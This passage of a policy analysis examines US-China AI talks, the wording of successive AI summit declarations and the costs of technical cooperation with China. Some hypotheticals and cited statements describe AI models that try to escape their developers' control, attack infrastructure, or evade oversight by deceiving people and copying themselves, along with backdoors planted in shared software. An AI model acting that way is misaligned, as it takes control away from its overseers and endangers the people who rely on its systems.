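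The two governments would find it harder to agree on a case where criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to break into an American bank. Washington might expect a warning, but the developer may not know who is using its model, and Beijing could take the request as an accusation. A near miss, where a laboratory stops its own model's attempt to escape, would be harder still. Other developers could learn a lot from a report, but the laboratory would be admitting a weakness to its main foreign rival when no harm had been done.

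Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to deal with these questions in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that there had been too little time for details in September. The post suggests three subjects for the next round:

- how to classify AI risks by severity, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
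- which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what to do if a government fails to report one;
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

The second subject would oblige the two governments to use the channel, rather than just make it available to them. This goes well beyond the September texts, and an unofficial post is weak evidence that Beijing would accept such a duty.

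Bessent had different but also ambitious plans for the dialogue, and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is a considerable change in what a Western government will consider, since Britain left China out of the talks on model testing at Bletchley in 2023. The two sides can exchange good practices without handing over the questions used to test for biological weapons. Testers can explain how they choose experts, or how they check that a model is not hiding an ability, and still give away nothing that would help an attacker.

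### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. In an interview that Reuters reported in AsiaOne, Bessent called their understanding on military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, but he described it in three ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

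The broadest version would apply to a drone choosing a target. The narrowest might apply only to the order that starts a campaign, and the drones could then choose their own targets. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a computer's list of a thousand targets in one afternoon would count as involved in every strike.

China's official account is shorter and more general. Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention military decisions or any reply from Trump about AI. Official summaries leave out a lot, and "human control" could include weapons, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong. But it makes the understanding weaker than the one reached in Lima, which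 appeared in both governments' accounts, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

The evidence for an agreement on "minimum guardrails" is even weaker. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report that doesn't explain what the guardrails are. According to the same report, the leaders also agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January, but Reuters treated its future as unsettled two days later. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

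| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | The same |
| Next session of the dialogue (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans involved in military decisions, or at least in major ones | AI always under human control; no mention of the military |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Not in Bessent's description, which refers to "other safeguards" | Not in Xinhua's account |

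Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so the governments may be counting the leaders' own conversation as the session. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next session as scheduled for that month, in a caption to an article by the legal scholar Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting or its results.

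Officials may have met in private, which would help them speak candidly, but then other countries could not know what they had discussed. If they did not meet, the dialogue missed its first deadline, and the September promise looks more like the one that led to a single session in Geneva. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the minimum standard that the summits have failed to produce.

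Trump and Xi will have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Reuters expects the meeting, their fourth of the year, to settle the tariff truce and a plan for each country to cut duties on about $30 billion of the other's goods. Officials have said much less in public about what it might achieve on AI.

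In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) cited unnamed sources who said in July that the American hosts had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for the two presidents' meeting. If so, the two leading AI powers will use an inclusive forum mainly to meet alone.

### Advantages of negotiating in private

Direct talks can be fast. Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit, and the two governments announced it about a week later. The UN took almost two years to hold the first session of its dialogue on AI after promising it. But the two governments moved quickly partly because they left out the details, and agreeing on a definition of an incident will take longer.

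Two governments can also discuss information that they would never share in a meeting of ninety governments. If a test shows that a model can find a serious flaw in banking software, each additional person who learns of the flaw makes a leak more likely. The United States and China both want to keep such information from criminals and terrorists, but each has reason to be wary of sharing it with the other, whose intelligence services would like to exploit the same flaw. Warnings would therefore be easiest to share once a fix was ready, or when the danger was already spreading.

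The greatest advantage of direct talks is that the two governments can bargain across subjects. At an AI summit, a government that wants China to hold back a dangerous open-weight model can offer little in return except the same restraint. In Washington, the two sides discussed AI along with tariffs, coal, rare earths and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China could accept a limit it disliked in return for something it wanted more. This is one way around Underdal's law of the least ambitious program.

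Advanced chips would be the most obvious thing to offer China, but the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Better chips would also strengthen the Chinese developers whose models worry Washington, so trading them for safety might increase the danger. Lower tariffs would avoid that problem, though American negotiators may prefer to trade them for soybean sales.

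### Dependence on trade and on two leaders

The same link to other subjects could end the talks. AI is now on the agenda of the trade consultations, so a collapse of the trade truce could also stop the discussion of incidents. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the current goodwill. The political scientist Zhiqun Zhu (2026) writes in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* that domestic pressure may lead Trump to approve new arms sales to Taiwan, which would undermine efforts to stabilise relations.

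China has stopped useful talks for such reasons before. In August 2022 it suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. An AI channel could likewise fail during the kind of crisis it is meant to calm.

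A two-party dialogue ends if either party leaves. Larger forums have quarrels too, but they can continue after a member leaves. Although Russia's departure hurt the Nuclear Security Summits, the other countries still held the 2016 summit.

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president, and Trump's successor may have little interest in a dialogue that Trump built around his own meetings with Xi. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to solve this problem. He told the Associated Press that their emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management could make stability between the two countries more durable. This is plausible, but it requires officials to meet when the presidents do not, and there is no public evidence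 yet that they have held such meetings on AI.

California might be able to cooperate with China before the federal government does, but a state cannot conduct its own foreign policy, and the federal government would be unlikely to let it exchange sensitive information with China. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation could be slow and that California could go first, building trust and a framework for others to adopt. Many of the leading American AI labs are in the state, which already regulates them.

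### Countries outside the talks

An accident in an American or Chinese data centre could damage hospitals in Brazil and banks in Germany, but the new channel does not guarantee Brazil or Germany a warning. A nuclear precedent shows what kind of incident two governments can handle alone. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An agreement between two countries made sense because the main danger was that one of them would mistake an accident for an attack.

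Accidents at nuclear power stations needed a different arrangement. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that commits each member to notify any country that an accident might affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention specifies which kinds of facility it covers and what information a warning must contain. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

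AI incidents include both kinds. The escaped agent that seems to be attacking Shanghai resembles the first, and two governments can deal with it alone. A faulty agent spreading errors through the world's banking software resembles the second, because the countries that need the warning may not have helped build the system.

Countries could set up more two-way channels, but the 28 countries and the EU that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration would need 406 for each to reach every other directly (29 × 28 ÷ 2). With a shared system, each would need only one connection. The United States could pass warnings to its allies and China to its partners, which would reduce the number of channels, but the two governments would then decide what the others heard, and a government aligned with neither might hear nothing.

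One drawback of a shared system is that a government may hesitate to report an embarrassing accident to 28 others, even if it would have told one. Governments could use both arrangements together. If an incident might look like an attack, a government could alert the other power within hours. Once it knew that other countries were at risk, it could send everyone a shorter notice without the technical details.

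Other countries also cannot check what the two powers agree to. A limit on publishing dangerous models could be too lenient and still suit both of them, because companies in both countries gain users by publishing models. The limit would not cover developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, and it could conflict with the EU's AI Act. European companies and regulators would then have to work with a standard the EU did not help write.

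### Whether a wider forum would still be needed

The Chinese government presents the talks as secondary to the UN. When a journalist asked in September whether they would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Making the UN the main channel suits Beijing, which has more support there than Washington does. The Trump administration rejects global rules, so for now it may see direct talks as a substitute for the UN.

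The experts at the Brookings Institution's dialogue in July 2026 thought the United States and China would need to cooperate on a specific problem before the UN could achieve much. The September channel is a small step in that direction. If the two governments agreed on what counts as a serious incident, other countries could adopt the definition without first settling the quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

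The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came about in a similar way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it. Over the following months, countries without nuclear weapons won changes, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The superpowers' agreement made the treaty possible, and the changes gave other countries more reason to join, although India never signed.

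This suggests that Washington and Beijing should bring other governments a draft for the incident channel that can still be changed. The EU, India and Brazil are likely to want to help write the rules, as the GovAI workshop in 2023 expected China would.

A wider forum can help the direct talks in return. If a dispute over chips or Taiwan stopped the talks, American and Chinese officials would still have a reason to attend the same summit in Geneva in June 2027. They could also borrow definitions from the summits' scientific report, which each side may find easier to accept than a text written by the other.

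Direct talks could come close to replacing a forum for limiting the danger from open-weight models. As long as nearly all the most capable models come from the United States and China, a limit that both countries enforced would remove most of that danger, though this would become less true as developers elsewhere caught up. Direct talks cannot replace a forum for sharing warnings about accidents that spread, because most of the countries at risk would not take part in the talks.

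## The difficulty of agreeing on shared language about safety

A warning system or a minimum standard for publishing models needs a written text that the US, China and the EU would all have to accept. They have accepted the same text at only two AI summits. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 mentions "catastrophic" harm, while the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 doesn't contain the word "safety".

### From "catastrophic" harm to "security aspects"

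In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". One cause they gave was "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which covers loss of control. They made milder promises, agreeing to identify risks, support research and develop "respective" policies, meaning that each government would write its own. They also twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

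The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three Seoul texts, which vary in how specific they are. The leaders mentioned only a "broad range of risks". The next day, their ministers were more specific than any summit has been since. They named help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models.

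In the Paris statement, governments called only one danger a risk, the one to "information integrity", meaning false and misleading content. The English version from the Prime Minister of Canada deals mostly with access to AI, energy, jobs and international cooperation. In it, governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but add almost nothing to that work.

The official version of the New Delhi Declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not mention risk. One of its phrases resembles a weaker version of one in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", whereas in 2026 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

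The newest text, the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, comes from outside the summit series. Leaders of the Pacific Rim economies issued it on 19 November. Its passage on innovation refers to "digital and emerging technologies" and mentions AI only in the title of an earlier initiative (APEC, 2026). The dangers the passage lists are data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse.

| Text | Strongest words about danger | What governments undertook | Major powers endorsing |
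|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm; "issues of control" | Study risks together; write their own policies | US, China, EU, UK |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | "Broad range of risks" | Support safety institutes and joint research | US, EU, UK |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "Severe risks", including weapons and evading oversight | Identify danger thresholds; promote outside evaluation | US, EU, UK |
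| Paris statement, 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Widen access; study energy use and jobs; start the UN dialogue | China, EU |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | Cooperate; take note of voluntary projects | US, China, EU, UK |
| Shenzhen Outlook, 2026 | "Deliberate misuse" of technology | Promote adoption; encourage members to address online harms | US, China (the EU and UK are not members) |

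At first sight, the table supports Underdal's law of the least ambitious program. The two texts that describe grave dangers in detail had 28 or 29 original endorsers. The Paris and New Delhi texts, which are much weaker on safety, had 60 and about 90.

The number of signatories explains vague language less well than it seems to. The eleven leaders in Seoul, all from friendly governments, named no particular danger, and APEC has only 21 members. The Bletchley Declaration, which both China and the United States signed, contained the strongest warning of all. The participation of both rivals did not rule out strong language in 2023, at least in a text that required so little of anyone.

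Priorities and governments changed along with the number of countries. France wanted to discuss investment and the public interest, and India wanted to discuss development. Britain elected a new government in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. The change of American president is the easiest to trace in the wording. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Eleven months later, under Trump, the United States declined to sign a Paris text with many similar phrases.

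There are only six texts, and too much changed between them to tell how much each cause contributed. The change of government in Washington probably mattered more than the number of signatories, since the 21 APEC members, including the United States under Trump, were vaguer about AI than the 60 endorsers in Paris.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. Theft of a model's parameters is a security problem, while a model deleting a hospital's records because it misunderstood an instruction is a safety problem. A model that resists its developers' attempts to switch it off belongs mostly under safety, because there may be no enemy. A text that mentions only security can therefore leave out loss of control without anyone having to argue for excluding it.

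Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The words around it usually make the meaning clear. *Shipin anquan* is food safety (whether food is fit to eat), while *liangshi anquan* is food security (whether there is enough of it). With AI, the context is often not enough to tell whether a phrase means "AI safety" or "AI security". The International Atomic Energy Agency avoids this problem by using a different Chinese word, *anbao*, for nuclear security. But the Chinese government used *anquan* in its name for the Nuclear Security Summits.

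The statement from an APEC forum on AI, held in the Chinese city of Chengdu in July 2026, shows how negotiators can use the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". China's internet regulator published the statement in Chinese and English. The Chinese text encourages AI development that puts *anquan* first (APEC, 2026). The English text encourages development that "prioritizes security" and never uses the word "safety". A Chinese official could accurately report home, based on the Chinese text, that the United States had backed safe AI, and an American official could accurately tell the White House, based on the English text, that the statement was about security.

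The US and Britain have both moved towards "security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its testing body that June. The EU still prefers both words. China gives up the least whichever word is chosen, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In Chinese official usage, *anquan* also covers political security, meaning the Communist Party's hold on power. A European minister who endorses "secure AI" with hackers in mind may later hear a Chinese official describe censorship as a way to make AI secure.

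### Other disputed words

The word "inclusive" causes trouble because governments mean different things by it. China and many poorer countries use it to ask for a voice in the rules and a share of the technology. European governments also use it to mean including women, minorities and speakers of small languages. For the Trump administration, it recalls the diversity programmes that Trump ordered federal agencies to close on his first day back in office. The Chengdu forum's theme contains the usual Chinese word for "inclusive", but the English version, probably deliberately, avoids the word and uses "for Good and for All", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

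The word "sustainable" connects AI with energy use and with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which most governments support. In March 2025 an American diplomat told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" those goals. After that, a host who wanted the United States to sign a statement had good reason to avoid the word.

China has been more willing to accept references to human rights than one might expect. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which promises to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and the Paris statement, which calls for AI to be "human rights based". China can accept the phrase partly because it treats economic development as the most important right. The leaders in Seoul went further and pledged to promote "democratic values", which China would have found harder to accept. The New Delhi text, whose endorsers include Iran,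 Russia, Myanmar and Cuba, does not mention human rights. China's earlier endorsements suggest that it was not the only government that preferred to leave them out, and perhaps not the main one.

Almost all governments favor the word "sovereignty", but they can use it for different purposes. In New Delhi, governments agreed to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". China and the Trump administration can both cite the phrase against outside checks, and the EU can cite it when it applies its own AI Act.

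China and poorer countries have pressed hardest for equal access to technology, and China's complaint is largely about American chip controls. American officials can accept "access" when it means customers for American products. The New Delhi text is compatible with both positions. In it, governments recognised that "removing structural barriers" to research infrastructure would help science. A Chinese reader may count export controls among those barriers, while an American reader may think of unreliable electricity.

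"Human control" also has two meanings. In talks about weapons, it means that a person approves an attack, while in talks about frontier AI, it means that developers can correct or stop a system. Public descriptions of what Trump and Xi have agreed mostly concern the first meaning. The summit texts concern only the second, because they leave out military uses. An opening note in the Paris statement, in the copy credited to the French foreign ministry, limits it to civil applications "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Of the texts that both Washington and Beijing have endorsed, only Bletchley's openly addresses the possibility of people losing control of a civilian system.

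### "Super intelligence" and the missing words in Shenzhen

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake". Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026) says Trump directed that all United States documents use "super intelligence" instead and hoped the rest of the world would follow. On 29 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that he had said the term would be mandatory in the United States (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026).

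Walker points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass human intelligence. In October 2025, many of them signed a statement calling for a ban on developing such systems until scientists agreed that this could be done safely. If "super intelligence" meant every chatbot, that proposal would sound like a ban on chatbots, and governments would need a new word for the systems that worry researchers most.

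The dispute over the name may already have affected an APEC text. In 2025 the APEC leaders adopted an *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative* (APEC, 2025). China wanted more in 2026, and a few days before the Shenzhen summit it was seeking a "declaration" with tangible results on AI (EconoTimes, *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that a proposed statement paired safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy (*China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda*, 2026). The same day Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026).

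Two days later the leaders issued an "Outlook" instead of a declaration. It refers to "digital and emerging technologies" where one would expect "AI". A companion statement on jobs, also from APEC (2026), uses the same phrase. So does the Chinese version that Xinhua published, so translation does not explain the wording. The word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") appears only once in that version, in reference to safety at work.

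The most likely explanation, though it is a guess based on the timing, is that the Americans would not sign a text that said "artificial intelligence", others would not sign one that said "super intelligence", and everyone could accept a phrase that avoided both. The leaders may instead have wanted a broader category that also covered other new technologies. Zhu thought the summit had more pomp than substance in any case.

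### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

The United States published no list of objections to the Paris statement. Vice President Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech at the summit, but the statement imposes no regulation, so the speech doesn't fully explain why the United States refused to sign.

The text offers better clues, because almost every paragraph contains something that an official who had just begun to carry out Trump's orders would have objected to. Its endorsers placed their work under the Sustainable Development Goals and a French-led pact "for People and the Planet", three weeks after Trump ordered the US out of the Paris climate agreement. They mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity. They wanted to avoid "market concentration", which in AI mostly means large American companies, and they reaffirmed their commitment to start a dialogue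 and a scientific panel at the UN.

Britain complained that the text did too little. A government spokesman told reporters that Britain agreed with much of it but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a better answer to the hard questions about national security. The wording partly supports this complaint, since the statement calls for AI to be "secure" but never mentions national security, hacking or biological weapons. The statement's exclusion of military uses does not justify these omissions, because a terrorist who uses a commercial model is misusing a civil technology. Britain endorsed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it had no general objection to the French agenda.

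A less flattering explanation is that Britain was following the United States. The British government denied it, and the renaming of its institute that week suggests its interest in security was real. But Britain and the United States have made the same choice on every AI summit text so far, and Britain later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which doesn't mention national security either. The new American position may not have determined Britain's, but it must have made refusing much easier.

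France would have struggled to revise the text at the last minute to satisfy Washington. On 4 February, the secretariat of the Council of the EU used its *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) to ask the member states' ambassadors to approve the text. The Council extended the deadline for the written vote twice before all the member states agreed on the evening of 6 February. The version sent to delegations the next day, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had only "a minor update in the title". Any serious concession to Washington would probably have sent the text back to 27 governments just before the summit opened.

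The American and British complaints differed, but a host could address both by cutting the language on sustainability, gender and the UN and adding some on security. India did roughly that a year later.

### How New Delhi won over both powers

The New Delhi Declaration omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were both in the title of the Paris statement. It also drops the references to the UN's dialogue and scientific panel, gender equality, market concentration, the earlier summits, the safety institutes and the *International AI Safety Report*, which the United States had declined to back. The negotiations were private, so outsiders can't say who asked for each deletion, but nearly all the deletions made the text easier for the Trump administration to endorse.

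China got much of what it usually asks for. The section on sharing AI resources comes first and emphasizes affordable access for all countries, and the declaration also includes favorable language on open-source applications "where appropriate". China had already endorsed stronger language on safety at Bletchley, so it gave up nothing by accepting a weaker text. The EU lost more of the language it cared about than any other party. But it kept its AI Act, and refusing to endorse the declaration would have left it outside a text that both Washington and Beijing had endorsed.

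The other reason so many governments agreed is that the declaration commits them to nothing in particular. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* shows that each of the seven themes comes with a project or set of principles that governments may use or ignore. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to basic resources. The Trusted AI Commons, the part closest to safety testing, is a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices.

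Governments "take note" of most of these projects rather than endorsing them. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The Paris text uses the same phrase for the companies' safety commitments from Seoul. A government could endorse the New Delhi Declaration and join none of its projects without breaking its word.

The only rules on security that the declaration recognizes are "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", which it lists after companies' voluntary measures. India's defenders may be right that this wording was needed to get the United States and China back into one text. They may also be right that the Trusted AI Commons could become useful if testers from both countries put their methods in it, but the declaration gives nobody the job of asking them to.

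### How negotiators settle a text

The host usually writes the first draft and sends it to the other governments. Their officials send back changes, and the drafters put square brackets around disputed wording. Suppose a draft read, "Governments will [ensure] [encourage] [safety] [security] testing of frontier models." The choice of verb determines whether governments have promised anything, and the choice of noun determines which tests count. Negotiators can trade, so that one side gets its verb and the other its noun. They can also keep both nouns, which produces long phrases like "safe, secure and trustworthy", or look for a new word that nobody objects to, such as "trusted".

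A single word can decide whether a country joins an agreement. In the last hours of the Paris climate talks in 2015, American lawyers noticed wording in the draft that rich countries "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions. "Shall" would have created a legal duty, and the president might have needed the Senate's approval to join. The organisers changed the word to "should" and read out the change in a list of technical corrections.

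Many forums adopt a text by consensus, meaning no member formally objects. APEC works this way, so a single member can block a text. At the 2018 summit in Papua New Guinea, the United States and China could not agree on a passage about trade, and APEC leaders issued no joint statement for the first time. No government has such a veto at the AI summits. France kept its wording and lost two signatures, while India seems to have prioritized getting signatures over keeping particular wording.

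When settling a question directly would end the talks, negotiators may choose words that each side can read in its own way. The United States and China did this when they established diplomatic relations in 1979. In the English text of the communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which normally means "recognises" and suggests agreement. Neither government has accepted the other's reading, but relations have lasted for more than 45 years.

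Negotiators can also move the difficult material out of the main text. The Seoul leaders put their most practical ideas, including joint tests and the monitoring of "AI harms and safety incidents", in an annex and introduced them with the words "may include". A chair can go further by issuing a summary in their own name, which others don't have to endorse. Before the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states, seven technology companies and others spent seven months on AI governance. Its two chairs, Singh and Verdier, published the results under their own names in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Such a summary can record ideas that one government would have blocked, but no government has to defend them afterwards.

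### Foundation or cover

Diplomats often defend a vague text as something to build on, and the ozone agreements show that it can be. In 1985 governments meeting in Vienna disagreed about how to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses in aerosol sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. They settled for a convention that required cooperation on research but set no limits. They also passed a resolution calling for talks aimed at reaching a protocol in 1987. In September of that year governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century.

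UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, is the standard warning about ambiguous wording. Its English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has argued ever since that the absence of "the" before "territories" allows it to keep some of them. Arab governments have pointed to the French text, *des territoires occupés*, which they read as meaning all of them. The resolution was useful as a basis for the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, but almost sixty years after its adoption, governments still disagree about what it requires.

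The important difference is that the Vienna negotiators openly left limits out and set a date to try again, while the 1967 negotiators wrote a sentence that both sides could claim as a victory. New evidence also helped the ozone talks when British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting. And Vienna produced a binding treaty, which no AI summit has done.

By this measure Bletchley was a fair start. Governments named the danger openly, commissioned a scientific report and agreed to meet again in 2024. Like the Vienna text, theirs set no limits, and they did not pretend that it did. The natural next step was to propose danger thresholds before Paris, as they had planned, but they failed to do so. The New Delhi text also lacks limits and includes no plan to add them. Its best defence is that China and the United States will find it easier to come to Geneva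 in 2027 after endorsing something together than after another public refusal.

The Chengdu statement deserves more suspicion because it concerns open-source models, the subject on which China's cooperation matters most. In the English text, APEC members encourage one another to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". The Chinese text uses *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety. If a company in Hangzhou checked its model's code for flaws that hackers could exploit, but published the weights without testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have provided strong security assurance in the ordinary English sense. Someone who reads *anquan* as safety would say that it had skipped the most important test. An American company could do the same and also say that it had provided strong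 security assurance.

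## How a forum could include China and limit the costs

Critics fear that China's participation would hurt other governments whatever text the meeting produced: Chinese officials would learn technical secrets, a government that uses AI for repression would gain respectability, one power could block everything, and allies would stop speaking candidly. Premise (5) is that governments can keep these costs below the benefits. This is easy to defend for a two-day meeting of ministers, but much harder to defend once experts from rival countries start testing models together.

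### Knowledge that is safe to share

The risk of revealing secrets comes from the expert meetings that a successful summit would lead to. Ministers rarely know technical secrets, and at a summit they mostly read speeches that their officials have checked. But a government that wants to know whether a model can help make a nerve agent needs advice from people who know how to make one, and their questions alone could reveal a lot to a rival.

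*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways that cooperation between rivals on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks. It could help a rival catch up, or expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give the rival a chance for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

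They looked for these dangers in four kinds of work. They found fewer in written protocols, such as shared definitions and procedures, and in methods for verifying claims about AI systems. They found more in shared computers and software, and in evaluations, which test what a model can do. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, but an evaluator has to find the best performance a model is capable of, and the techniques for doing this can also improve the product. For example, researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks. The instruction is useful in testing, and some developers now build it into their models.

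The table applies this reasoning to particular topics, starting with the safest to share.

| Topic | What sharing it could give away | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a serious incident; a standard reporting form | Almost nothing | Open summit |
| How to tell whether a test is reliable; tests for false or biased content | Little | Experts from any country |
| Report on an accident, after a fix | Embarrassing facts; hints about similar flaws elsewhere | Warning system |
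| Standards for protecting a model's parameters | Little if general; a company's weak points if detailed | Experts, on general principles only |
| Methods for checking claims about data centres | Hardware and security arrangements | Inspections with agreed limits |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | Improvements a rival could use at once | Trusted allies |
| Questions and answers from biological and hacking tests | Help with a weapon or an attack | One government, or very close allies |

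A single subject can include both harmless and dangerous details. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers. The government can tell others what kind of agent it was, how much damage it did and how staff stopped it, and none of this would help anyone build a better model. But if a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, a report that included the conversation would pass on the instructions. That report should name only the model, the type of danger and whether the developer had fixed the problem.

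Even test scores can be sensitive, because a government that wanted its own model to be good at hacking could use a detailed score to measure its progress. Countries could instead share only whether a model scored above or below an agreed level.

Rivals have shared safety technology without giving away much else. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors that had a fixed resolution.

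Their favourable view of verification is of limited use because neither Washington nor Beijing seems ready to admit inspectors. They also compare the risks of cooperation without measuring its benefits, and several of them take part in dialogues with Chinese scientists, which may make them more optimistic than a security official would be. But a summit would add little to the knowledge the two countries already exchange. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers.

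### Respectability for a repressive government

Liz Truss objected in 2023 that Britain should not honour a government that uses technology to oppress people. This objection is harder to answer, because China gains some prestige from every summit it attends and no precaution can prevent that. The gain is small, however, for a permanent member of the UN Security Council that hosted the American president twice in 2026.

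A shared text could do more harm than a group photograph, because Chinese officials could quote a promise of "secure" AI when they defend censorship. Some safety research would help censors directly, because a method that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

A host can reduce this danger by limiting joint work to accidents, weapons and loss of control, and by excluding rules about what models may output. It can also insist on a reference to human rights, which China accepted at Bletchley and in Paris.

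Switzerland has shown some interest in addressing human rights in AI. In June 2025 BAKOM described a Swiss summit as a chance to highlight international law and fundamental rights in AI. La Télé reported that Albert Rösti, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition at the UN dialogue in July 2026, named arbitrary surveillance as one of the threats from AI. But the New Delhi Declaration left out human rights, and if the Swiss want them in the Geneva text, they may have to accept fewer signatures.

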